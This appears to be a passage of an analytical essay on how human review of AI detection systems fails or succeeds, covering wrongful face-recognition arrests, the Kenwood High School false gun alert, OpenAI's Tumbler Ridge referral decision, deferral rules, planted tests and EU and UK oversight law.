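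The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the victim picked Williams out of a photo line-up after the software suggested him. Her choice repeated the facial comparison that had brought him into the case, though it would have looked like confirmation. Height was independent evidence, because face-recognition software measures only the face. The eight-inch difference between the description and his recorded height was also far too large to blame on shoes or a poor estimate. Investigators could have compared the two heights in a minute and used phone records to test his account of where he was.

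In November 2026, the inspector general for the police department, part of the city's Department of Investigation, reproduced the Legal Aid letter in a report. The inspector general concluded that the department largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology, which requires it to publish policies on how it uses such tools, but identified gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping. An agency can therefore follow a transparency law and still have weak checks on individual matches. The department said it was reviewing the report.

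Williams's arrest is one of seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition that Legal Aid says it has seen in five years. The true number could be higher, because these are only the cases that came to one organisation.

### The Jacksonville arrests

In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) attributes several mistakes in Jacksonville, Florida, to police treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, rather than as leads that needed independent investigation.

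Police in nearby Jacksonville Beach accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported that he told police he was more than 300 miles away at the time, and that a facial recognition match was the key evidence they used against his alibi. He was later cleared and joined a lawsuit against the police department in June 2026.

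The officers rejected Dillon's alibi because of the match, when they should have used the alibi to test the match. Suspects do lie about where they were, so the officers didn't have to take his word for it. But phone, bank or toll records could have supported or refuted his claim to have been 300 miles away without relying on anybody's judgment of a face.

### The Kentucky ruling

A federal court has considered what the law requires when an officer skips such checks. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence Police Department detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

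According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio's complaint says department policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, not to establish identity by itself. It accuses Kilmer of relying solely on the match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has argued that any misconduct did not violate clearly established law.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. At this stage, Meredith also denied the detective qualified immunity, a protection that often shields officials from such claims. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the complaint is true, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. As a trial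 court's decision, it also does not bind other courts.

Judges provide another human check because they normally have to approve arrest warrants, but they can consider only what the police disclose. In the ruling, Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. If an application describes a software match only as an identification, the judge has no reason to ask about lookalikes. The most useful evidence in this case was probably at the bank, where a detective could have tried to find out who was at the counter when the cheque came in.

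### "Only a lead"

The British government answers such cases by saying, in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, that a match is "only ever one piece of intelligence". Police also have grounds to say that most searches harm no one. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, so nearly 98% of the searches gave officers nobody to pursue. Wilding and Boffey wrote that, as of November 2025, British forces had told police chiefs of no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

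This defence is somewhat persuasive. If three in four searches return a face but only a few produce a lead, operators must be rejecting many lookalikes. The two figures come from different police forces and possibly different years, and the Scottish count includes searches of a child-abuse image database, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable rejection rate. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that operators approve whatever the software returns.

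But the share of searches that do harm is as misleading here as the rate per face was for live face recognition. Suppose 300,000 searches produce 6,000 leads, and ten of those leads end in a wrongful arrest. The rate is one in 30,000 searches but one in 600 leads. Premise 4 concerns the rate per lead, which is the risk to someone whose face an operator has confirmed.

The absence of reported arrests was also weak evidence, because it relied on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes and left out people whom officers had questioned but not arrested. Police arrested Choudhury two months after that November count. When he complained, Thames Valley Police conceded that bias in the software might have played a part, but an officer told him there was no need to raise the matter as wider organisational learning.

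To test the defence, forces would need to follow each search from the probe image to the end of the case. They would record the threshold, the faces returned, the operator's decision, what other evidence the investigator found before acting, and whether anyone was questioned, arrested or cleared. Even then, if officers drop a lead, they may never learn whether the person was guilty, which is the selective-labels problem again.

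A controlled test would avoid that problem. A force could mix pictures of volunteers who have no custody photograph into its ordinary work, without telling the operators which ones they are. Any match an operator confirmed for those pictures would be a mistake. Adding volunteers whose photographs are in the database would show how many true matches the operators reject. If some operators also judged the faces before seeing the software's score or ranking, the force could measure how much seeing it changes their judgment.

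## Failures between the human check and the response

Premise 4 depends on the reviewer's judgment and on the decision taking effect, so that a dismissed alert goes no further and a confirmed one brings help. At a Maryland school in October 2025, reviewers correctly dismissed a gun alert, but armed police still came. In June 2025, staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviewed a user's messages about gun violence. The company did not tell the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

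### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while they waited for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged a school camera image of Allen and gave it a 90% probability of showing a firearm, according to the friends' later lawsuit, which Matthews describes.

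Two groups of people then checked the image. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reported that the school system had chosen to outsource the review of alerts to Omnilert. The school system's own safety staff looked at whatever Omnilert passed on. Omnilert's reviewers thought the object looked like a gun and forwarded the image within seconds. The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

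| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's safety director, a safety manager and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

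*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the students' version of what followed. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

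### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. According to The Banner, the principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

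In Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot to the county police. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert. The report that officers responded to, of a suspicious person with a weapon, left out that the source was software and that three people had found no threat, though the remark about Omnilert suggests that at least one officer knew the source.

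WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported the inspector general's further warning that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police become involved. But the police department already knew about the cancellation, even though the officers who went to the school had not seen it. The department's own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert, and Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, which would include the ten police recipients.

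School officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. The inspector general also found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had no individual training. It is therefore hard to know how well the principal understood what to do with a notification.

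### Which stage failed

The detector raised a false alarm, though the inspector general disputed the popular account of it. The software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Omnilert's spokesman also blamed the lighting and the colours of the bag, and told The Banner that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen said the image, which police had shown him, "looked like a bag of chips."

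Omnilert's reviewers then made the same mistake as the software. They do remove most false alarms, and the inspector general found that they filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts needed a call to the police, so 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts for the school system and fewer than four that needed a call. The company prefers to pass on doubtful images because, it said in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". A student injured in the Antioch High School shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026, accusing it of that error.

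The school system's safety staff caught the error within two minutes. This catch is good evidence for premise 4, since a second human check corrected both the software and the first check. The failure came afterwards, when someone outside the check started a response that the reviewers had decided against.

The school system says it had assigned this decision clearly. Only its safety department validates or cancels alerts, and other staff receive them "for awareness purposes". Its spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central office security staff. If the spokeswoman got the rule wrong at first, it was probably not obvious to principals either. The school system retrained all administrators in November 2025 and said that the inspector general's report affirmed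 its own review.

Omnilert apologised to the students in November 2026 but defended the process, saying of the quick cancellation, "That is exactly why human review matters." The cancellation shows that the reviewers could recognise a false alarm, but the review failed at one of the school system's purposes for it, which is to keep armed officers away from unarmed students.

The four students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They allege negligence, false imprisonment and an unreasonable search. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), they accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols" to protect against false alerts. That seems too strong, because there was a procedure and the safety staff followed it. Their narrower claim, that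 gaps in communicating the cancellation allowed the armed response, fits the inspector general's findings much better. The court has not yet ruled, and the police maintain that the officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

### The finding of no bias

Allen and his friends are Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. The office found no bias, explaining that the software considers the object, not a person's race or gender. But Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that the technology works fairly on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and he asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students.

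The inspector general's explanation doesn't rule out bias, because software can make more errors for one group without taking race into account, as the tests of face matchers showed. One false alarm can't establish bias either, so testing for it would require comparing the gun detector's false-alarm rates for different groups of students on the same cameras.

Davis's question about the principal concerns human judgment, so examining the software could not answer it. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that Black students make up 39% of the county's enrolment but 62% of its suspensions. This disparity is a reason to take the question seriously, but it is not evidence about why this principal made this call.

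### Many recipients, many deciders

Officially, three people decided what to do about the Kenwood alert, but any of the fifteen recipients could set off a police response. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 3% with three recipients (1 − 0.99³) and about 14% with fifteen (1 − 0.99¹⁵).

Sending alerts to many people also has a benefit, because someone else may notice if the safety staff wrongly cancel an alert for a real gun. The school system has in effect lowered its threshold for calling the police, apparently without meaning to. A lower threshold usually means fewer misses but more false alarms.

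Charles County, another Maryland district with Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. He said he can usually send the principal a picture of the student and ask who it is, then contact the parents if, for example, the student was playing with a toy weapon. This uses the principal's local knowledge without making the principal a second decision-maker. Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, but he evidently doesn't count alerts triggered by toys. Charles County has far fewer students than Baltimore County, so its record is only weak evidence that its arrangement is safer.

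### Why a cancellation carries less force

When safety staff cancel a gun alert, recipients should be almost certain that there is no gun. Suppose 1% of the alerts that reach a school show a real gun, and the staff judge 99% of alerts correctly, whether or not there is a gun. Before they decide, the odds of a gun are 1:99. The staff are 99 times as likely to cancel an alert for a harmless object as one for a gun, so a cancellation lowers the odds to 1:9,801, a probability of about 0.01%.

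Suppose also that ignoring a real gun would be 1,000 times as bad as calling the police needlessly. A principal should then call if the chance of a gun is above about 0.1%. A principal who has seen only the alert should call, and one who has also seen the cancellation should not. On these invented figures, the Kenwood principal could have weighed the danger sensibly and still done the wrong thing because of one unread text message.

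A principal who reads the cancellation may still hesitate to rely on it. The alert comes with a picture and a video, while the cancellation is a short message that arrives after the principal has seen what looks like a gun. As with students' written threats, a principal also risks far more blame for ignoring a real danger than for calling the police needlessly, which usually looks like caution. At Kenwood, students suffered most of the harm from that caution.

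### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

The Associated Press reported in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) that OpenAI's abuse-detection efforts had identified the shooter's account the June before the attack, for "furtherance of violent activities". ChatGPT is a general-purpose model, but the system that flagged her had the narrower task of finding misuse. According to The Decoder, she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. The automated system passed her posts to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting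 Canadian police. The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

OpenAI said the account had not met its standard for a referral, but published versions of that standard differ. The Decoder reports it as a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard reports it as a "credible or imminent plan". A believable threat with no date attached would fail a test that requires both credibility and imminence, but could pass if either were enough. "Risk" is also broader than "plan", since someone may be dangerous before they have planned anything. Journalists may have introduced some of these differences, but a reviewer would need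 to know the exact wording.

According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026), OpenAI had said by 26 February that it had changed its policy and that the new version would have sent the messages to the police. It promised further steps to satisfy the Canadian government, which had demanded answers. If OpenAI is right about the new policy, the same alert and messages would have led to the opposite decision, so the standard mattered more than anyone's ability to interpret the messages. But a company can always write a rule that catches a case it already knows about. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many other users OpenAI reports to the police under it and how many of those are dangerous.

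The ban also had limited effect. OpenAI later found that Van Rootselaar had a second account, eWEEK reported in *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026). Banning an account enforces a company's rules but doesn't involve anyone visiting the user or asking whether they have a gun.

### Judging the decision without hindsight

When the staff read the messages in June 2025, they did not know what the writer would go on to do, as readers do now. Many people write about violence without intending any, and the arrest of the Tennessee girl over a joke in a school chat shows how much harm a mistaken report can cause. No one knows what the police would have done with a referral, or whether it would have prevented an attack eight months later.

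The reported disagreement among employees is better evidence against the decision because it existed at the time, but it is not conclusive. Some staff may also have urged referrals for users who never hurt anyone. A fairer test would mix these messages with similar ones from harmless users and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute what the reviewers concluded. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, the plaintiffs in a California lawsuit say OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Both statements could be true if employees recommended a referral while accepting that the case did not meet the written standard.

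The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT kept engaging with Van Rootselaar's violent plans. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those figures help to defend the chatbot's replies but do little to justify the decision not to refer her. So many refusals could themselves be a warning sign, depending on when they happened and how many harmless users have similar totals.

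Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven lawsuits in California, and school staff and students who were there announced another 30 in September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

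OpenAI has argued that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 7 December it asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not share a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep all the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The logs may show how specific the messages were, which would help settle whether they met the standard, but not whether the standard was a good one.

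### Authority, standards and consequences

The reviewers at Kenwood could cancel the alert but could not stop a colleague from reporting it again. At OpenAI, the employees who reportedly wanted to alert the police could only recommend it. Leaders may have good reasons to make that decision themselves, including users' privacy. But the system's accuracy then depends on the leaders' judgment as well as the reviewers', so a test of the reviewers alone would not measure the accuracy of the whole system.

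A reviewer also has to know what a decision means to the next person. Omnilert's spokesman said that its staff had "verified" the Kenwood image before forwarding it for assessment. To the staff, "verified" seems to have meant that the object looked enough like a gun for someone else to check, but a principal could easily take it to mean that there was a gun. Two checks can be weaker than they look if each reviewer relies on the other to be careful.

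How sure a reviewer should be that a threat is real before alerting the police depends on how the police will respond. If a needless armed raid does 100 times as much harm as a needless conversation, and both would prevent an attack equally well, the odds of a real threat should be 100 times as high before a reviewer triggers the raid. A reviewer can't set a sensible standard without knowing whether the police will send one officer to talk to a family or eight with guns drawn.

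### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

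The idea partly fits Kenwood. The Public Justice Center called on the school system to hold the principal "fully accountable", with dismissal if warranted. According to ArcaMax, the police defended their officers and pointed out that the principal had made the report after the safety team cancelled the alert. The principal had some control and could have waited to reach the safety office before involving the resource officer. But the principal did not design the notifications, and Omnilert's staff had passed on a bag of crisps as a possible gun. Criticism has also extended beyond the principal. The Public Justice Center wanted an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions, the inspector general criticised the school system's procedures, and the students are suing the company, the county and individual officials.

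So far, the Tumbler Ridge case does not fit the idea well. The employees who reviewed the account were closest to the alert, but the plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. One likely reason is the press reports that some employees had argued for a referral and their leaders had overruled them. Without those reports, the public might have heard only that OpenAI's reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning, and many people would probably have blamed the reviewers.

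## How to divide the work, and what the law requires

The choices an agency makes before the first alert largely determine whether a reviewer can correct a detector. These include who checks the alerts, what that person sees and who can act on the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. Most of the useful changes take time or money, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

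### Who does the check

An agency can assign the check to someone who has information the detector lacks or can get it within a minute or two. In a school, this might be a safety officer who can open a second camera and phone the drama teacher. The results from Colorado's child-protection teams and Copenhagen's dispatchers fit this idea, but neither trial varied only what the reviewer knew, so the size of the benefit has not yet been measured.

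Reviewers with local knowledge are expensive. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed the state's 24 school districts. One reported paying $2,000 to $5,000 a year for software subscriptions, depending partly on how much monitoring the vendor provided. Another put the average cost of a full-time employee at $82,000. A district can save money by letting remote reviewers remove the obvious false alarms and sending the rest to its own staff, as Baltimore County does, but its staff never see a real gun that a remote reviewer has dismissed. Local staff can also be prejudiced against students they know.

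Reviewers need authority as well as information. According to *Data Governance*, they should know they may overrule the machine, and doing so should not harm their careers when managers measure them on speed. Former Gaggle reviewers described a quota of 300 items an hour, which makes both harder to achieve.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can look at a picture without a score or a box on it, record an answer, and only then see the machine's answer. This keeps the machine's mistakes from influencing the reviewer's first judgment. Campagner and colleagues describe the ideal as conditional independence, meaning that for a given true answer, an error by the machine does not make an error by the person more likely. Hiding the machine's answer can't fully achieve this, because a dark picture may still lead both to make a mistake.

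*Data Governance* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Verdicts also swayed people in the experiment with labelled pairs of faces. Judging first protects a person's opinion from this influence, but it doesn't teach them when to abandon that opinion. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis first in all seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, yet the clinician and AI together did better than either alone in only three.

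The method suits retrospective face searches, where an operator could compare each face with the probe image before seeing its rank or score. It is harder to use for camera alerts, because a reviewer who receives only alerts already knows that the system flagged every clip. The agency would have to mix in clips that raised no alert, and adding one for every alert would double the number of clips to review.

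Once there are two separate answers, the agency needs a rule for combining them. Campagner and colleagues discuss acting only when both the person and the machine see a threat, and acting when either does. If each finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags 10% of harmless objects, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Guns found | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 90% | 10% |
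| Act only if both see a gun | 81% | 1% |
| Act if either sees a gun | 99% | 19% |

Requiring both the AI and the human reviewer to flag a threat makes more sense when threats are rare, because nearly all the errors would otherwise be false alarms. A reviewer who confirms or dismisses the AI's alerts is already applying this rule, which misses any gun that either of them fails to flag.

### Deferral

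A good deferral rule compares the machine and the person on each kind of case, and passes a case to the person if

machine's expected error > person's expected error + cost of the person's time

with all three in the same units. For example, a detector might produce 900 daytime alerts and 100 at dusk. It judges 2% of the daytime alerts and 30% of the dusk ones wrongly, while the reviewer gets 5% and 15% wrong. The machine alone would make 48 errors and the reviewer alone 60. If the machine settles the daytime alerts and the reviewer settles the rest, they make 18 + 15 = 33, before counting the reviewer's time.

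A simpler rule sends the reviewer the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest, but it ignores how often the reviewer gets those cases wrong. If the dusk pictures are so dark that the reviewer gets 40% of them wrong, deferral produces 58 errors, ten more than the machine alone. The rule must therefore account for the reviewer's error rate on each kind of case, and the agency has to keep measuring that rate, since a reviewer who now sees only difficult pictures may perform differently.

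Most of the work on deferral is theoretical. Campagner and colleagues report a proof that finding a rule that achieves complementarity is computationally infeasible in general, although a rule can be useful without being the best possible. They also point out that either the person or the AI decides each case, so the other's judgment goes unused. In the 2026 experiments, people needed direction to the right few cases, and the Dane County researchers estimated that showing the bail score selectively would reduce errors. Both findings give deferral some support, but neither study tested it in a working agency.

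For gun alerts, a cautious division of work would let the machine dismiss an alert or pass it to a person, but never call the police by itself. Someone should review a random sample of the dismissals, because otherwise nobody will learn which were wrong.

### Evidence from another source

Before police use force or make an arrest, they can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the picture the AI analyzed. Suppose a face match has a 10% chance of being right, and phone records would place 90% of guilty suspects near the crime but only 10% of innocent ones. If the records place this suspect near the crime, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 50%. If they place him elsewhere, it falls to about 1%. A second officer looking at the same two photographs would rarely change the probability that much.

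The wrongful arrests of Alvi Choudhury and Trevis Williams show how easily such evidence can contradict a match. But these cases don't establish how many guilty people would escape while police looked for that evidence, and no trial reviewed here has measured this. Obtaining phone records also intrudes on the privacy of people who turn out to be innocent.

A possible gun leaves much less time. The other source might be a second camera or a member of staff who can see the student from a safe distance. A school would also need an exception for shots or for someone visibly threatening people, when people could die because of the wait.

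### One gate for alerts

With a single gate, nobody outside the review team receives an alert until the team confirms it. This would have kept the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School from reaching the principal. Charles County already uses this system, but its record is weak evidence, and a controlled comparison would be better.

Maryland's districts often do the opposite. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety, several people receive and follow up on each video alert "for redundancy", in case one of them misses it. That worry is sensible, but a backup reviewer can address it. If the reviewer on duty fails to answer one alert in 50 within 30 seconds, and unanswered alerts then go to an equally reliable backup, both will fail on only one alert in 2,500, assuming their failures are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the school's network went down.

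The gate also has to control what happens after confirmation. If officers open a live page instead of a screenshot, they will see a later cancellation. The Maryland inspector general who reviewed Kenwood recommended more staff training before alerts reach a response team, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

### Planted tests and records of disagreement

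An agency can measure reviewers' attention by secretly adding cases whose answers it already knows, as researchers did with mammograms. Such cases are also useful in training, and *Data Governance* recommends including some that the machine gets wrong. Reviewing the added cases takes time, however, and a test case passed on as a real alert could send armed police to a school.

The agency can also gather evidence from ordinary cases by recording the reviewer's first answer, the machine's answer, the final decision and what turned out to be true. It can then check the correction conditions, which concern how often the reviewer and the machine were each right when they disagreed. Reviewers can also learn from the outcomes, though the evidence that feedback helps human-AI pairs is only suggestive.

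Such records are hard to keep because investigators may never learn the truth about a dismissed alert or an abandoned lead. A log of students' harmless objects and gestures is also a privacy risk, so a school should delete the pictures once it has counted the result, unless it needs them for an investigation or a complaint.

### A school system with 2,000 alerts a year

A school system's gun detector might raise 2,000 alerts a year, two of which show a real gun. Reviewing each alert for two minutes would take only 67 hours a year. The larger problem is that managers couldn't judge reviewers by how they handle real guns, because it would take 50 years to collect 100 such cases, and a real alert that was wrongly cancelled might never be discovered.

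When students are away, testers use the school's own cameras to film staff carrying replica guns or harmless objects. They keep the clips that trigger the detector, add 100 of each kind to the reviewers' queue over a year, and block any test clip from leaving the review screen. The reviewers wrongly cancel 15 of the 100 replica-gun clips and wrongly confirm two of the 100 harmless-object clips.

Applied to the real alerts, these rates give

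- false alerts wrongly confirmed: 1,998 × 2% ≈ 40 a year
- real guns wrongly cancelled: 2 × 15% = 0.3 a year, or about one every three years

The reviewers have removed 98% of the false alarms. They still confirm about 42 alerts a year, and only 1.7 of those show a gun, so 96% of the confirmed alerts are false.

Both estimates are rough because each rests on only 100 tests. The 95% interval for guns wrongly cancelled is about 9% to 24%. For harmless objects confirmed, it is 0.2% to 7%, or between five and 140 needless responses a year. Real alerts will soon narrow the second range, because somebody finds out after each response whether there was a gun. The managers have to rely on planted tests to measure how often guns are wrongly cancelled, so they should use most of the tests for that. Even if reviewers caught all 100 replicas, their true miss rate could still be about 3%.

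The tests may also overstate how well the reviewers perform. Staff may recognise a colleague or notice that the corridor is empty. The replicas also raise the share of alerts that show a gun from 0.1% to 4.6%, and in the laboratory searches for tools, people missed fewer targets when targets were more common. If the school runs the tests permanently, reviewers will always work with that higher share, and the tests may make them more attentive. If it stops after a year, their performance may get worse without anyone noticing.

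### When to redesign the check or switch the detector off

The managers can compare checks by how many needless responses each produces for every real gun it confirms. The last row below assumes that a local reviewer with a second camera and a telephone mistakenly confirms 0.2% of harmless objects as guns and cancels the alerts for 5% of real guns.

| Check | Needless responses a year | Real guns cancelled a year | Needless responses per gun confirmed |
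|---|---|---|---|
| None, respond to every alert | 1,998 | 0 | 999 |
| Confirm one alert in ten at random | 200 | 1.8 | 999 |
| Remote reviewer in the test | 40 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Local reviewer with a second source | 4 | 0.1 | 2 |

A reviewer who confirmed alerts at random would cut needless responses by 90% and could look effective in a report that omitted the results for guns. The last column shows that these confirmed alerts are no more likely to show a gun than unreviewed ones. If planted tests show that reviewers confirm replicas no more often than harmless objects, the check is useless and needs a new design.

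The remote reviewer is far better than no check. Removing that check would prevent the wrongful cancellation of 0.3 real gun alerts a year, but it would add 1,958 needless responses, or about 6,500 for each such alert. Still, 24 armed responses to harmless students for every gun may be more than a community will accept. The school system should set its limits before it sees the results. It might redesign the check if reviewers cancel more than 10% of replicas or if needless responses exceed ten per gun. The remote reviewer exceeds both limits. Adding a local reviewer only for the 42 confirmed alerts would reduce needless responses, but it couldn't recover real gun alerts that the remote reviewer had already cancelled.

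The managers should switch the detector off if no check they can afford brings the ratio within their limit. They could first try a milder response, such as sending a trained staff member to look from a distance, because a community can tolerate more false alarms when nobody responds with a weapon drawn.

After the Antioch High School shooting, Nashville's schools extended weapon detection across the district, and by March 2026 the system had detected at least six guns, according to SecurityInfoWatch. That is a benefit, but staff might have found some of the guns anyway, and finding a gun doesn't always mean a shooting was prevented. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that such systems reduce incidents. Maryland districts reported licence costs of $100 to $300 per camera each year, or $5,000 to $15,000 for a school with 50 cameras. Many also needed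 better locks, doors and radios, which might be a better use of the money.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The people overseeing them must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

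A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt systems used for migration, border control, asylum or law enforcement, where a mistake can lead to an arrest, if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The two-person rule wouldn't cover a program that only detects gun shapes, because it doesn't identify people.

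Two checks help most when the people don't see each other's answers. If each wrongly accepts 20% of lookalikes and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. If the second person knows the first has confirmed the match, the figure could be much closer to 20%. Any rule that requires two people to agree will also reject more true matches than a single check would. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

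None of these duties applies yet to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that bought a face matcher in 2026 could therefore use it for several years before Article 14 applied.

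Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough. They believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it obliges suppliers only to make awareness possible. The bias arises in the agency that uses the system, where workload and management also affect it. The Act requires agencies to choose competent overseers, but regulators would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would help if the standards also called for planted tests, which have known answers.

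### The British plan

Britain has no single law on police face recognition, so forces rely on a mix of general rules. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, reported on audits of five forces in England and Wales. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them, at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The regulator wanted clearer senior oversight, better training and records, and checks that the systems were accurate.

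On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace the existing patchwork of laws. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor compliance. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police should use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, and that all the technology must pass independent tests for bias. In extreme cases the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using it. A statutory code of practice would set detailed rules.

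These plans are not law and depend on a Police Reform Bill that would cover England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals and asked who will decide whether each technology works, what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice and whether the new body will have enough resources.

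A former head of counter-terrorism policing, whom the Home Office quoted in support, relied on "a real police officer making the final decision". But an independent test of the software doesn't measure how often that officer accepts a wrong match. The code of practice could require forces to test their operators as well.

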